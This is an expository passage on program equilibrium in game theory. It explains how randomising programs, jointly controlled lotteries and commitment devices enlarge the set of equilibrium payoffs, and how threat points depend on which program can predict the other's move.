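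Program equilibrium payoffs are also individually rational, meaning that each player *i* gets at least *v*ᵢ. The other programs can test only whether *i*'s text is identical to some other submitted text, so they must respond in the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. Let *s*₋ᵢ be the mixed strategies they use in that case. Player *i* could submit a program that makes the best move against *s*₋ᵢ. If its text would match another player's, *i* can add a line that does nothing. This program earns the maximum over *s* of *u*ᵢ(*s*, *s*₋ᵢ), which is at least *v*ᵢ because *v*ᵢ is the smallest value that this maximum can take. Player *i* must get at least as much in equilibrium, since otherwise *i* would gain by switching to this program.

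In a richer language, the other programs could analyse *i*'s text and respond accordingly. With two players, *i* could still guarantee *v*ᵢ by privately drawing its move from the mixture given by the minimax theorem. The threat point can change when there are more players.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, deterministic programs can reach only two pairs of equilibrium payoffs, (3, 3) and (1, 1), because each of the other two outcomes gives one player less than the threat point.

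With random moves, the players can reach a region of payoffs instead of only these two points. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row expects 1 − *p* + 3*q* and Column expects 1 − *q* + 3*p*. Row gets at least 1 if *p* is no more than 3*q*, and Column gets at least 1 if *q* is no more than 3*p*. The players can therefore use a pair of probabilities in some program equilibrium exactly when each cooperates at least a third as often as the other. Two thirds of all pairs meet this condition, and the payoffs from these pairs fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔).

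Row can get at most 3⅔, when Column always cooperates and Row cooperates a third of the time. Column then gets exactly 1, the same as it would get by submitting a program that always defects, so it would neither gain nor lose by leaving this equilibrium for that program.

No point in the region is better for both players than (3, 3). Their payoffs add up to 2 + 2*p* + 2*q*, which reaches 6 only if both always cooperate, so in every other case at least one player gets less than 3. Random moves allow unequal splits, but these lower the total. Between (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1), Column loses three units for every unit Row gains. Random moves also add many equilibria that are worse for both players than (3, 3). For example, in the equilibrium where each cooperates with probability 0.1, each expects only 1.2.

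### When correlation makes no difference

A shared coin would not enlarge this region. Suppose the players used one to take turns, with Row alone cooperating on heads and Column alone on tails. Each would get 0 half the time and 4 half the time, for an average of 2. If each instead tossed a private coin to decide whether to cooperate, each would still expect 1 − ½ + 1½ = 2.

The two methods give the same result because the payoffs are additively separable, meaning that player *i*'s payoff is a sum *u*ᵢ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂ + … + *u*ᵢₙ in which each term depends on one player's move. Cooper and colleagues explain that the average of such a sum is the sum of its terms' averages, however the moves depend on each other. So if each player's program independently chooses each move as often as that player did in some correlated play, every player's expected payoff stays the same.

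In a game with two players and two moves each, a player's payoffs are additively separable only if the numbers on one diagonal of the table have the same sum as those on the other. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma they do, since 3 + 1 = 4 + 0. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 4, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but the sums would differ. Taking turns would then give each player 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Programs that cooperate independently with probability *p* would give each player

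3*p*² + 7*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 5*p* − 3*p*².

This peaks at about 3.08, when *p* = 5/6. So private randomness makes both players slightly better off than deterministic cooperation in this version, but the gain is only about a sixth of what a shared coin would add.

### The entry game

The gap is much larger in a game from Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a draft from 2007. Two firms each decide whether to enter a market:

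| | Column enters | Column stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row enters | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Row stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Entering strictly dominates staying out, so the only equilibrium of the base game gives each firm 1. Each firm's threat point is also 1, since the worst a rival can do is enter. Deterministic programs cannot do better, because every other outcome gives some firm 0.

If Row enters with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row expects *pq* + 10*p*(1 − *q*) = 10*p* − 9*pq*, and Column expects 10*q* − 9*pq*. When both use the same probability, each expects 10*p* − 9*p*². This is largest at *p* = 5/9, where the slope, 10 − 18*p*, is zero and each firm expects 25/9, or about 2.78. Because this payoff is above the threat point of 1, Tennenholtz's program can make it an equilibrium. Each firm gets nearly three times as much as in the base game, so both gain from private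 randomness, unlike the players in the original prisoner's dilemma.

Still, 2.78 is far below the average of 5 that each firm would get by taking turns. With *p* = 5/9, both firms enter with probability 25/81 and both stay out with probability 16/81, so exactly one firm enters slightly less than half the time. Entering less often would reduce collisions but leave the market empty more often.

Unequal probabilities reduce this waste, but only by favouring one firm. For independent draws, the best payoffs available are those with *p* + *q* = 10/9. Along this line, Row's payoff simplifies to 9*p*² and Column's to 9*q*². Some of the possibilities are:

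| How the firms choose | Row expects | Column expects | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each enters independently with probability 5/9 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 5.56 |
| Row enters with probability 2/3, Column with 4/9 | 4 | 1.78 | 5.78 |
| Row enters with probability 7/9, Column with 1/3 | 5.44 | 1 | 6.44 |
| A fair shared coin picks the one that enters | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A shared draw picks Row with probability 0.9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

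With independent draws, Row cannot get more than 5.44 without pushing Column below the threat point. A shared draw would raise that limit to 9. If the firms played the game many times, they could alternate, which is why the folk theorem for repeated games covers payoffs like (5, 5). Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover such payoffs, so Cooper and colleagues restate it and qualify "feasible" with "without correlation".

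### Why independent draws leave gaps

Independent draws always produce what mathematicians call a product distribution, in which the probability of each combination of moves is the product of the players' separate probabilities. In the entry game this means that

P(both enter) × P(neither enters) = P(only Row enters) × P(only Column enters),

since both sides equal *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*). If the firms take turns with a fair coin, the left side is 0 and the right side is ¼, so no choice of *p* and *q* can reproduce it. The restriction becomes more severe as the number of players grows. With ten players and two moves each, independent play has ten probabilities to set, while a joint distribution over the 1,024 combinations has 1,023.

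*The Payoff Region of a Strategic Game and Its Extreme Points* (Tu and Juang, 2017) compares the payoffs that players can reach through correlated play and through independent mixing. Correlated play gives a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Its corners are payoffs from fixed moves. Independent mixing gives a connected set inside it, which includes all the same corners but may bend inwards between them. In the entry game, if Column holds *q* fixed while Row varies *p*, the pair of payoffs moves along a straight line from (0, 10*q*) to (10 − 9*q*, *q*). The lines for all values of *q* together fill the region that independent mixing can reach. Its upper edge curves inwards along part of a parabola, on which the square roots of the two payoffs sum to 10/3.

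Tu and Juang also show that for any weighted total of the players' payoffs, some combination of fixed moves achieves the maximum, so randomising never raises it. Randomising helps in the entry game only because the outcomes with the highest total, (10, 0) and (0, 10), each leave one firm below its threat point.

When an acceptable fixed outcome does exist, mixing independently for the sake of fairness can leave the players worse off. In another game, each player has three moves. They get (4, 4) if both choose the first, (8, 2) if both choose the second, (2, 8) if both choose the third, and nothing if their choices differ. A shared coin that selects the second or third move would give each player 5 on average. With private coins, the players would match only half the time and expect 2.5 each. They would do better to submit programs that always choose the first move, which gives each player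 4. No independent mixture gives both of them more than that.

Kalai and colleagues find it surprising at first that Tennenholtz's theorem leaves such gaps. Their model uses commitment devices instead of programs, and each device outputs a single move, so one would expect Tennenholtz's randomising programs to reach more payoffs, but they reach fewer. Kalai and colleagues attribute the difference to his restriction that each player picks one program for certain. He had left lotteries over programs for later study. If the players may randomise over their devices or programs, both firms in the entry game can get 5.

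### Agreeing on a target and on a text

A larger set of equilibria also gives the players more to disagree about. Tennenholtz's program contains its target, so programs with different targets have different texts. Suppose Row submits a version that gives Row 3.5 and Column 1.5, while Column submits one that gives each of them 3. Each program detects that the other's text differs from its own and defects, so each player gets 1, although both wanted to cooperate.

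This can happen even if each player acts sensibly on their own beliefs. Suppose Row believes that Column will submit the version that favours Row with probability *b*, and the equal version otherwise. Row expects 3.5*b* + (1 − *b*) from submitting the version that favours Row and *b* + 3(1 − *b*) from submitting the equal one, so the first is better for Row whenever *b* is above 4/9. If Row submits it and Column submits the equal version, Row gets only 1. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) makes the same point about bargaining in general. Even though players in program games can make conditional commitments, they can miscoordinate if each is confident enough that the other will give way.

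Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs substantial coordination to achieve anything better than mutual punishment. As one remedy, they suggest a default, such as the individually rational outcome with the highest total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would select (3, 3). It works less well in the entry game with independent draws, where two lopsided outcomes, one favoring each firm, tie for the highest total of 6.44.

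Even without a choice of splits, mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so we need to explain why players would reach the cooperative equilibrium instead. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study this with replicator dynamics, a model of evolution in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. They model collusion between AI agents as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In their experiments, programs that received more information about each other evolved to cooperate more.

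For example, suppose programs in a large population meet in random pairs, and a fraction *x* of them compare texts while the rest always defect. The programs that compare texts earn 1 + 2*x* on average and the defectors earn 1, so comparing texts spreads from any starting share above zero. If the population instead contains two versions of the text-comparing program that differ only in spelling, the more common version earns more. The less common version dies out, although it would have cooperated just as well.

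Random moves make text comparison even more fragile because the text must now include probabilities. In the entry game, one firm might write 5/9 as 0.5556 and the other as 0.55556. Their programs would behave almost identically if they reached the target, but the texts differ, so both firms enter and get 1 instead of 2.78. The players must also write the same punishments, which they never use in equilibrium.

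## Can programs coordinate their random moves without an outside coin?

In the entry game, a fair shared coin that picks which firm enters gives each firm 5 on average, while programs that draw independently cannot give both firms more than 25/9. The firms can also average 5 each without an outside coin if each player tosses their own coin before submitting a program and writes the result into it as a 0 or a 1. Each program can then read both bits. Only Row enters if the bits match, and only Column enters if they differ.

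Row wants the bits to match and Column wants them to differ, so the choice of a bit is a form of matching pennies:

| | Column writes 0 | Column writes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row writes 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Row writes 1 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |

If Column tosses a fair coin, the bits match half the time whichever bit Row writes, so Row expects 5 either way. The same is true for Column if Row tosses a fair coin. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, because both players contribute to the draw and neither can change its odds alone.

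When Row chose randomly between "always show heads" and "always show tails" before submitting, Column's program could read the result and win every time. Here both programs need to read the two random bits so that each can work out the same winner, as if they had received a shared coin. The bits only have to stay secret until both players have submitted.

### Odds other than fifty-fifty

Suppose the players want Row to enter alone with probability 0.9 and Column to enter alone with probability 0.1. Each writes down a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the programs add the two numbers and keep the fractional part. Row enters if the result is below 0.9, and otherwise Column does. If Row's number is 0.62 and Column's is 0.71, the sum is 1.33, so the programs keep 0.33 and Row enters. The same method works for any other joint distribution if the players divide the interval from 0 to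 1 into one piece for each combination of moves, with each piece as long as that combination's probability.

Row cannot shift the odds. The numbers from 0 to 1 can be treated as points on a circle, with 0 and 1 at the same point. Adding Row's number to Column's rotates Column's point around the circle by the amount of Row's number. Column's point is equally likely to be anywhere, and a rotation doesn't change the length of any arc, so the result is equally likely to be anywhere too. This is true for every number Row could write, so it is also true for any lottery Row might use to choose one, provided Row chooses without knowing Column's number.

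Fortnow does the same with strings of *n* bits. The programs combine the two strings by exclusive-or, which gives a 0 wherever the bits are equal and a 1 wherever they differ, so 0110 and 1010 give 1100. For any string Row writes, each possible result comes from exactly one of Column's strings, so all 2ⁿ results are equally likely if Column's strings are. A table then assigns each result to a combination of moves, so the probability of each combination is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ. With four bits, the closest multiple to 0.9 is 14/16, or 0.875. With ten bits, it is 922/1024, or about 0.9004.

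When the other player draws uniformly, every number earns the same expected payoff, so a player gains nothing by drawing uniformly too, which is the indifference condition again. But if Row always wrote the same number, Column could choose the result, so the lottery is an equilibrium only if both draw uniformly.

A poor source of randomness is a weakness for the same reason. If Row's coin comes up 1 with probability 0.6 and Column knows this, Column can write 0 and win 60% of the time. Row can largely remove the bias by tossing the coin five times and writing 1 if the number of ones is odd, which happens with probability 0.50016. *Jointly Controlled Lotteries with Biased Coins* (2018) uses approximate lotteries in a game with many stages. Two players take several stages to randomly choose which player, if any, should quit, so they don't need an outside device to make the choice. The odds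 are only close to the intended ones, but no player can gain more than a small amount by deviating.

### Comparing texts that contain different numbers

Tennenholtz's program compares whole texts, so two players who wrote different random numbers into it would punish each other. For the lottery, the comparison has to ignore the number:

> My text ends with a random number. If the other program's text is identical to mine apart from its number, combine the two numbers and make my part of the resulting joint move. Otherwise, enter.

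The rest of the text must still match, including the table that turns the result into moves. A firm can now change the number without punishment, but gains nothing by it. Any other change makes the other firm enter, which leaves the deviating firm with at most 1. Since the lottery gives each firm an expected 5, the two programs are in equilibrium.

Fortnow's programs also extract the random string from the other program's text, but they respond to other deviations by running the deviating program first. He reduces payoffs slightly for each step of computation, so he has to check that no string saves time, and none does because all strings take equally long.

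The firm that loses the lottery gets 0, although it could have secured 1 by submitting a program that always enters. This is consistent with individual rationality, which only requires the expected payoff (here 5) to be at least the threat point (here 1). Once the numbers are public, however, the loser would like to withdraw its program, so the lottery works only if submissions are final.

### The commitment folk theorem

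*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), the published version of their 2007 draft, uses jointly controlled lotteries to prove a folk theorem without Tennenholtz's gaps. For every finite two-player base game, it constructs one larger game whose equilibria reach all payoffs that are individually rational and feasible with correlated play.

The players in this larger game choose commitment devices. A device could be a program, a lawyer with fixed instructions, or a shop's advertisement promising to match a competitor's price. A device space has a set of devices for each player and a rule that assigns a pair of base-game moves to every pair of devices. The devices respond to each other, not to the resulting moves, which rules out contradictory promises. If two shops each advertise a price $50 below the other's, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. A device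 space can't contain both advertisements, because its rule must give each shop a definite price for every pair of devices.

The devices are voluntary, so a player can still play the base game without committing or revealing a move in advance. For each move in that game, the player has a neutral device that makes the move whatever the other player chooses, and no device can respond differently to different neutral devices.

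In the construction that proves the theorem, every device has three parts: a target, a number between 0 and 1, and a fall-back move. The target is either a joint distribution over moves or a blank. If both devices have the same target and it isn't blank, they add their numbers, keep the fractional part and use it to look up the joint move. Otherwise, each device makes its fall-back move, so a device with a blank target is a neutral device.

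To reach a particular individually rational joint distribution, both players name it as their target and draw their numbers uniformly. Each also draws a fall-back move, independently of the number, from the mixed strategy that holds the other player to the threat point.

A player can't gain by deviating alone. Choosing a different number leaves the odds unchanged, and choosing a different fall-back move has no effect while the targets match. Choosing a different target makes both devices use their fall-back moves. The player who deviated then faces a mixed strategy against which no move earns more than the threat point, and the original target gave that player at least that much.

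In the entry game the fall-back move is always to enter. If both firms name the fifty-fifty target, each gets 5 on average, and a firm that names anything else gets at most 1. The same devices can give one firm 9 and the other 1, or any average of these outcomes.

Some punishments require a random fall-back move, as in matching pennies. The devices don't randomise, so the player has to draw the move in advance and write it into the device. In such games, an opponent who could read the move could exploit it. Kalai and colleagues exclude all devices that would do this, and say they did so to simplify the proof. Program games have no such restriction, so punishing a deviating program may be harder in them than this theorem suggests.

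### How many devices are enough?

The number in a device can have infinitely many digits, but a program is a finite text. A finite version of the theorem is enough in practice. For any whole number *n*, Kalai and colleagues give a finite device space that covers all individually rational joint distributions whose probabilities are multiples of 1/*n*. Each player draws one of *n* equally spaced numbers, and the devices add them as before. With *n* = 10, the firms can have probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. With *n* = 1,000,000, each number takes 20 bits.

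A finite set of devices usually cannot cover every payoff exactly. In the entry game, the individually rational payoffs that correlated play can produce form a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (9, 1) and (1, 9). The two payoffs add up to 10 everywhere on the sloping side. For the average to fall on that side, every outcome must total 10, so exactly one firm must enter every time. Among the devices that the players use in such an equilibrium, one firm's gain is therefore the other's loss. By the minimax theorem, all equilibria of such a game have the same payoffs.

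The players could use different subsets of their devices for different points on the side, but each pair of subsets gives at most one point. If each player has *m* devices, there are (2ᵐ − 1)² pairs of nonempty subsets. With ten devices each, the players could therefore reach at most 1,046,529 of the side's infinitely many points.

Kalai and colleagues show that when the base game's payoffs are rational numbers, a finite device space can achieve every feasible and individually rational payoff pair exactly in equilibrium only if those pairs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose, for example, that each player can give the other one unit at no cost. A player's own choice does not affect that player's payoff, so every pair of probabilities is an equilibrium, and the two moves of the base game are already enough to reach every point in the square of feasible payoffs.

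There are infinitely many programs, so a program game can go beyond any fixed finite device space. Fortnow still claims only to approximate each target arbitrarily closely, partly because there are more joint distributions than programs to generate them.

### Why drawing early achieves more

Players can reach a wider range of payoffs by choosing their devices at random than by using Tennenholtz's randomising programs, because the other side can see a draw made before submission and base its move on the result. If both players write such draws into their programs, the two draws together supply the shared randomness that the programs would otherwise need from outside.

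Kalai and colleagues note in their draft that players could also randomise over Tennenholtz's programs, but that the folk theorem would then not need the programs' own randomness. In the published version, they suggest that drawing a number in one's head may also be less demanding than building a device that randomises. But they acknowledge that random programs make it easier to punish with a mixed strategy.

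The gap does not depend on the exact payoffs of the entry game. Kalai and colleagues also use a version in which each firm gets 2 instead of 1 when both enter. If each enters with probability *p*, each expects 10*p* − 8*p*², which is at most 3⅛. A jointly controlled lottery still gives each firm 5.

### Signals and mediators

In a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players coordinate their random moves through a trusted outside mediator, who draws a combination of moves from a known joint distribution. *Cryptographic Implications for Artificially Mediated Games* (2010) describes how the mediator then privately tells each player which move to make. Players may disobey, but the distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by doing so, given their own instruction and the assumption that the others obey.

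A mediator of this kind does not help in the entry game. A firm told to stay out gets 0 if it obeys, but if it enters, it gets 10 when the other firm stays out and 1 when the other firm enters. It therefore ignores the instruction, and the only correlated equilibrium is for both firms to enter and get 1. Programs can reach 5 because a change in one program's text changes the other program's move, whereas a firm that disobeys the mediator does not affect what the other firm does.

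Signals do help in the battle of the sexes, where each player wants to match the other's choice. They can also help in games with more conflict if the mediator keeps part of the draw secret. Suppose each player can be bold or cautious. If both are cautious, each gets 6. If only one is bold, the bold player gets 7 and the cautious one gets 2. If both are bold, they get nothing. The mediator picks one of the three combinations other than "both bold", each with probability ⅓.

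A player told to be cautious expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from being bold. A player told to be bold knows that the other is cautious, so obeying is again best. Each player expects 5 overall. The mediator can't announce the full combination, because a player who knew that both were supposed to be cautious would be bold instead. Programs don't need this secrecy. Two programs that compare texts can both be cautious for certain, because a player who deviates faces a bold opponent and gets at most 2. Each player then gets 6 instead of 5.

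A more powerful mediator can move on behalf of the players who ask it to. Fortnow mentions models of this kind, in which the mediator is optional and follows a rule fixed in advance. In the entry game, the mediator could toss a coin to decide which firm enters if both firms use it, and enter on behalf of a firm that uses it alone. If one firm uses the mediator, the other expects 5 from using it too and at most 1 from not using it. The firms have to trust this mediator to provide both the shared coin and the punishment, whereas in the program game they provide both themselves.

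### When one player submits later

The lottery requires each player to choose a number without knowing the other's. Programs that only compare texts don't need this secrecy; in the prisoner's dilemma, for example, Column would still do best to submit a copy of Row's program after reading it. In the entry game, if Column reads Row's bit first, Column can write the opposite bit and get 10, which leaves Row with 0. Longer numbers don't help, because Column can still work out which number leads to the result Column prefers. If Row expects this, Row will submit a program that always enters, which secures at least 1.

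In *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games*, Wang, Rane and Ishwar (2013) found that when players try to replace a mediator with conversation, the joint distributions they can securely draw from depend on whether they may speak at the same time or must take turns.

One solution is for each player to submit a number in a sealed envelope. Kalai and colleagues imagine two people disputing something they cannot divide, such as custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. If both insist or both yield, each gets 0. They sign a contract, and each seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope. If the numbers match, the first person insists and the second yields. Otherwise, they do the reverse. A person who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5 whatever the other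 person picks.

Cryptography can replace the envelope. In 1983 the computer scientist Manuel Blum published a method for tossing a coin by telephone, where neither person can see what the other is doing. Kalai and colleagues describe a scheme in which a player commits to a 0 by publishing the product of two large primes, or to a 1 by publishing the product of three. In a toy version, 35 = 5 × 7 would stand for 0 and 105 = 3 × 5 × 7 for 1. Nobody knows a practical way to count the prime factors of a large enough number, so the bit stays hidden until the player reveals it by publishing the factors. The player can't change the bit in the meantime because every whole number has only one prime factorisation.

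This makes it safe for one player to submit after the other, but someone still has to reveal their factors first, and the other player then knows the result. Suppose Row reveals first in the entry game and Column learns it has lost. If the programs treated a refusal to reveal the factors like any other deviation, both firms would enter, and Column would get 1 instead of 0. Column would therefore reveal its factors only after winning and would expect (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Row would expect (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, which is below Row's threat point.

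The programs can avoid this by counting a refusal as a loss. They take the factors as an extra input, and a program whose owner doesn't provide them stays out. Both players must submit their programs before either reveals any factors. Otherwise, a player who learned they had lost could still submit a program that always enters.

### More than two players

With more players, the programs add all their numbers and keep the fractional part. The result is uniform as long as at least one player draws uniformly and the others choose without knowing that number. Even if nineteen of twenty players worked together, they could not shift the odds against the twentieth.

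Kalai and colleagues say that their theorem extends to any number of players if the punishers may correlate their moves, which they can do through their own lottery. Correlation can make a punishment harsher. Suppose that two punishers each show heads or tails, and a third player guesses a face and gets 1 unless both punishers show the other face. If the punishers toss separate coins, the third player expects ¾, and the punishers cannot lower this with any other independent draws. If they share a coin and always show the same face, the third player expects only ½. The third player's program must not be able to read the result of the shared toss, so numbers written openly in the punishers' programs would not be enough.

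Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, use the fractional-part lottery in games with seven or more players and keep the numbers hidden with encryption. Each player's commitment responds to messages instead of reading the other players' commitments. Each player publishes an encrypted random number that takes two keys to read, then gives one key to three other players and the second key to another three, so no single recipient can read the number early. The recipients later report their keys, and two honest reports of a key outvote one false one. The scheme needs seven players because each number has one sender and six recipients. If all payoffs are public knowledge, these commitments can reach every joint distribution that gives each player at least the threat point for correlated punishment.

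Conversation without commitments can also replace a mediator if there are enough players. *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (2025) gives a procedure for five or more players. They add random numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, so no player can bias the result. Each player receives at least three matching copies of their instruction. The procedure can reproduce any correlated equilibrium in a finite number of rounds. However, talking does not let players punish each other's programs, so both firms in the entry game would still get a payoff of 1.

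In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) study games in which any number of players write contracts that respond to each other's texts. For example, a state might exempt another state's residents from income tax only if the other state has a reciprocal law. To define "reciprocal", the law has to refer to itself. They make this possible by giving every contract a Gödel number and writing each contract as a formula that takes the others' numbers as input. They prove a folk theorem for games in which every player knows all the payoffs. According to Fortnow, their results resemble both Tennenholtz's theorem and the commitment folk theorem.

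If players have private information, contracts of this kind can support fewer outcomes than a central designer could, but the choice of a device can still convey information. Kalai and colleagues imagine a treasure buried in one of three places with equal probability. Two players live at the first two places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own place. They get it only if both go to the right place, and they cannot talk. Without devices, they succeed at most ⅔ of the time.

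Suppose each player submits a "stubborn" device if the treasure is at their own home and a "flexible" one otherwise. A stubborn device stays at home. A flexible device goes to the other player's home if it meets a stubborn device, and to the third place if it meets another flexible one. The players then always find the treasure. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to games with private information. The payoffs must also be incentive compatible, meaning no player gains by acting as if their information were different. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* also lets devices reveal private information when conditions set in advance are met.

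### Identical copies

The rule "if the bits match, Row enters" works only if each program can identify the player who submitted it. Tennenholtz's language provides this information. Without it, identical deterministic programs that receive the same input make the same move, so two of them in the entry game would both enter or both stay out.

Douglas Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, also from 1983, is a version of this problem with twenty people. They all receive the same letter and cannot communicate. If exactly one of them replies, that person gets a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Suppose the twenty players submit copies of the same program, with no index to distinguish them. If the copies are deterministic, either all of them reply or none do, so they always fail.

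Private randomness helps. If each copy replies with probability *p*, the probability that exactly one replies is 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹. This is largest at *p* = 1/20, where it equals (19/20)¹⁹, or about 0.38. No copy replies about 36% of the time, and two or more reply about 26% of the time. Since each copy is equally likely to be the only one to reply, each has expected winnings of about $19 million.

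The copies can do much better if each carries a visible random number and the copy with the largest number replies. Each player has to draw a number separately and write it into their own copy, because a number written in before copying would be the same in all twenty. The rule fails only if two or more copies tie for the largest number. There are 190 pairs of copies, so with ten-digit numbers the probability of any tie is less than 190 in 10 billion, or about one in 50 million.

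This works if the players have agreed to share the prize, but in Hofstadter's version the one who replies keeps it all, so each player wants to have the largest number. If the numbers can have at most ten digits, a player does best to write ten nines, and if all twenty do this, they tie and nobody wins. Removing the limit doesn't help. Fortnow considers a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins 100, or they get 50 each if they tie. Whatever lottery one player uses to choose a number, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time, so the game has no Nash equilibrium.

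The mistake is to use one number both to tell the copies apart and to choose the winner. Two players can fix this by each writing a separate fair bit along with the number. If the bits match, the player with the larger number wins, and if they differ, the player with the smaller number wins. A player who writes a huge number will almost certainly have the larger one, but still wins only half the time, because the other player's bit is fair and independent of both numbers.

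With twenty players, each copy's first number determines its rank, from 0 to 19. Its second is a whole number drawn uniformly from 0 to 19. The programs add the second numbers and divide by 20, and the copy whose rank equals the remainder replies. A player can try to get a particular rank but can't make that rank more likely to win, so apart from ties, every player has a 1 in 20 chance and expects $50 million. If one player submits a program that always replies, the other nineteen programs can detect the different text and all reply too, so the player who deviated gets nothing.

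## How does hidden randomness change the punishment of a deviating program?

Players can coordinate on a target using random numbers that every program can read, but a program that punishes may need to hide its own draw. Suppose Column deviates from an agreement in matching pennies. If Row's program can predict the move of Column's program, it plays the winning response and Column gets −1. If each program tosses a private coin, Column gets 0 on average. If only Column's program can predict the other's move, Column gets 1. Column's threat point therefore depends on which program can hide its move.

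### Three threat points for two players

Let *a* be a move of the deviating player *i*, *b* a move of the punisher and *q* a mixed strategy of the punisher.

| What the programs can foresee | Threat point of player *i* | In matching pennies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The punisher foresees the deviator's move | max over *a* of min over *b* of *u*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) | −1 |
| Neither foresees the other's move | min over *q* of max over *a* of *u*ᵢ(*a*, *q*) | 0 |
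| The deviator foresees the punisher's move | min over *b* of max over *a* of *u*ᵢ(*a*, *b*) | 1 |

From top to bottom, these are the maximin in pure moves, the value in mixed strategies and the minimax in pure moves. Each is at least as large as the one above it. A deviator who can hide a random draw could still make one fixed move, so the ability to hide cannot lower the payoff the deviator secures. For the same reason, a punisher who can hide a draw can punish at least as harshly as one who can't.

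In the prisoner's dilemma all three numbers are 1, because defecting is the harshest punishment whatever the deviator does. In the entry game, entering is likewise the harshest punishment whatever the deviator does. Hidden randomness affects the punishment only when the harshest punishment depends on the deviator's move.

In one such game, from Kalai and colleagues, a trend setter and a copier can each fight for a market in style A or style B, or give way. If both fight, the trend setter wants the styles to differ and the copier wants them to match.

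| | Copier uses A | Copier uses B | Copier gives way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend setter uses A | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter uses B | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| Trend setter gives way | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

If the copier's program predicts the trend setter's style, it copies that style and the trend setter gets 1. If the copier's program picks a style by flipping a private coin, either style gives the trend setter an expected payoff of (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If the trend setter's program predicts the copier's style, it picks the other one and the trend setter gets 3. The copier's threat points are also 1, 2 and 3.

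If the firms use a jointly controlled lottery to decide which of them gives way, their payoffs add up to 10, and they can divide the 10 in any way that gives each firm at least its threat point. Each firm's share can therefore be anything from 1 to 9 if punishers foresee deviations, from 2 to 8 if both sides can hide their draws, and from 3 to 7 if deviators foresee punishments. A lottery that gives the trend setter 1.5 is an equilibrium only in the first case, one that gives it 2.5 is an equilibrium in the first two, and an even split is an equilibrium in all three.

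The differences are starker in matching pennies, where the payoffs add up to 0. With threat points of −1, any division is an equilibrium, including one in which Column always loses. With threat points of 0, both players must get 0. With threat points of 1, there is no equilibrium, because the players cannot both get 1. This is why matching pennies had no equilibrium when deterministic programs could only compare texts and each player could store the other's programs.

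As an alternative to excluding devices that exploit a punishing style written in advance, Kalai and colleagues mention a device that punishes any opponent's device whose response depends on that style. This is harder to do with programs. Cooper and colleagues note that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether its output depends on a given random input, though one can check whether the program reads that input. The same difficulty arises in telling whether a program's output depends on a style written in its opponent's text. If the extra punishment were a fixed move, the opponent could also read it in the punishing program's text.

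The solution is simpler when programs have private randomness. Each firm writes a random number for the lottery into its program, but the program tosses a private coin to choose its style if it has to punish. The firms can then reach every division from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2.

### Fortnow's program runs the deviator first

In Fortnow's model, the punisher can predict a deviator's move because the programs are deterministic, although players may still choose their programs at random. Each program receives the text of both programs as input. A program can be any Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer, so it may contain loops and may run forever.

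Base-game payoffs must not be negative. If a program takes *t* steps to output its move, its owner's payoff is multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹². A billion steps would then reduce the payoff by about 0.1%, and a trillion steps would reduce it by about 63%. Each player's payoff is discounted only for the time their own program takes.

If a program never outputs a valid move, its owner gets 0. The other player gets the highest payoff their move could have earned, discounted for the time their program took. If neither program outputs a valid move, both players get 0.

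In equilibrium, each player draws a random string and writes it into this program:

> If the other program's text is identical to mine apart from its random string, combine the two strings and make my part of the resulting joint move. Otherwise, run the other program on our two texts. If it outputs a move, respond with the move that gives the other program's owner the lowest payoff.

If Column submits something else, drawing it from a lottery over programs doesn't protect Column, because Row's program runs the one drawn. Column's program could try to run Row's, but if each waits for the other to finish, neither finishes and Column gets 0. If Column's program stops waiting and makes a move, Row's program replies to that move.

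Column's program can therefore only output some fixed move *a*, to which Row's program replies with the *b* that is worst for Column. The best that Column can do is choose the *a* for which this worst payoff is highest, which gives

max over *a* of min over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*),

where *u* is Column's payoff. Any running time reduces this further. The formulas printed in Fortnow's paper take the minimum and maximum in the opposite order and use the other player's payoff, but the program in his proof gives the bound above.

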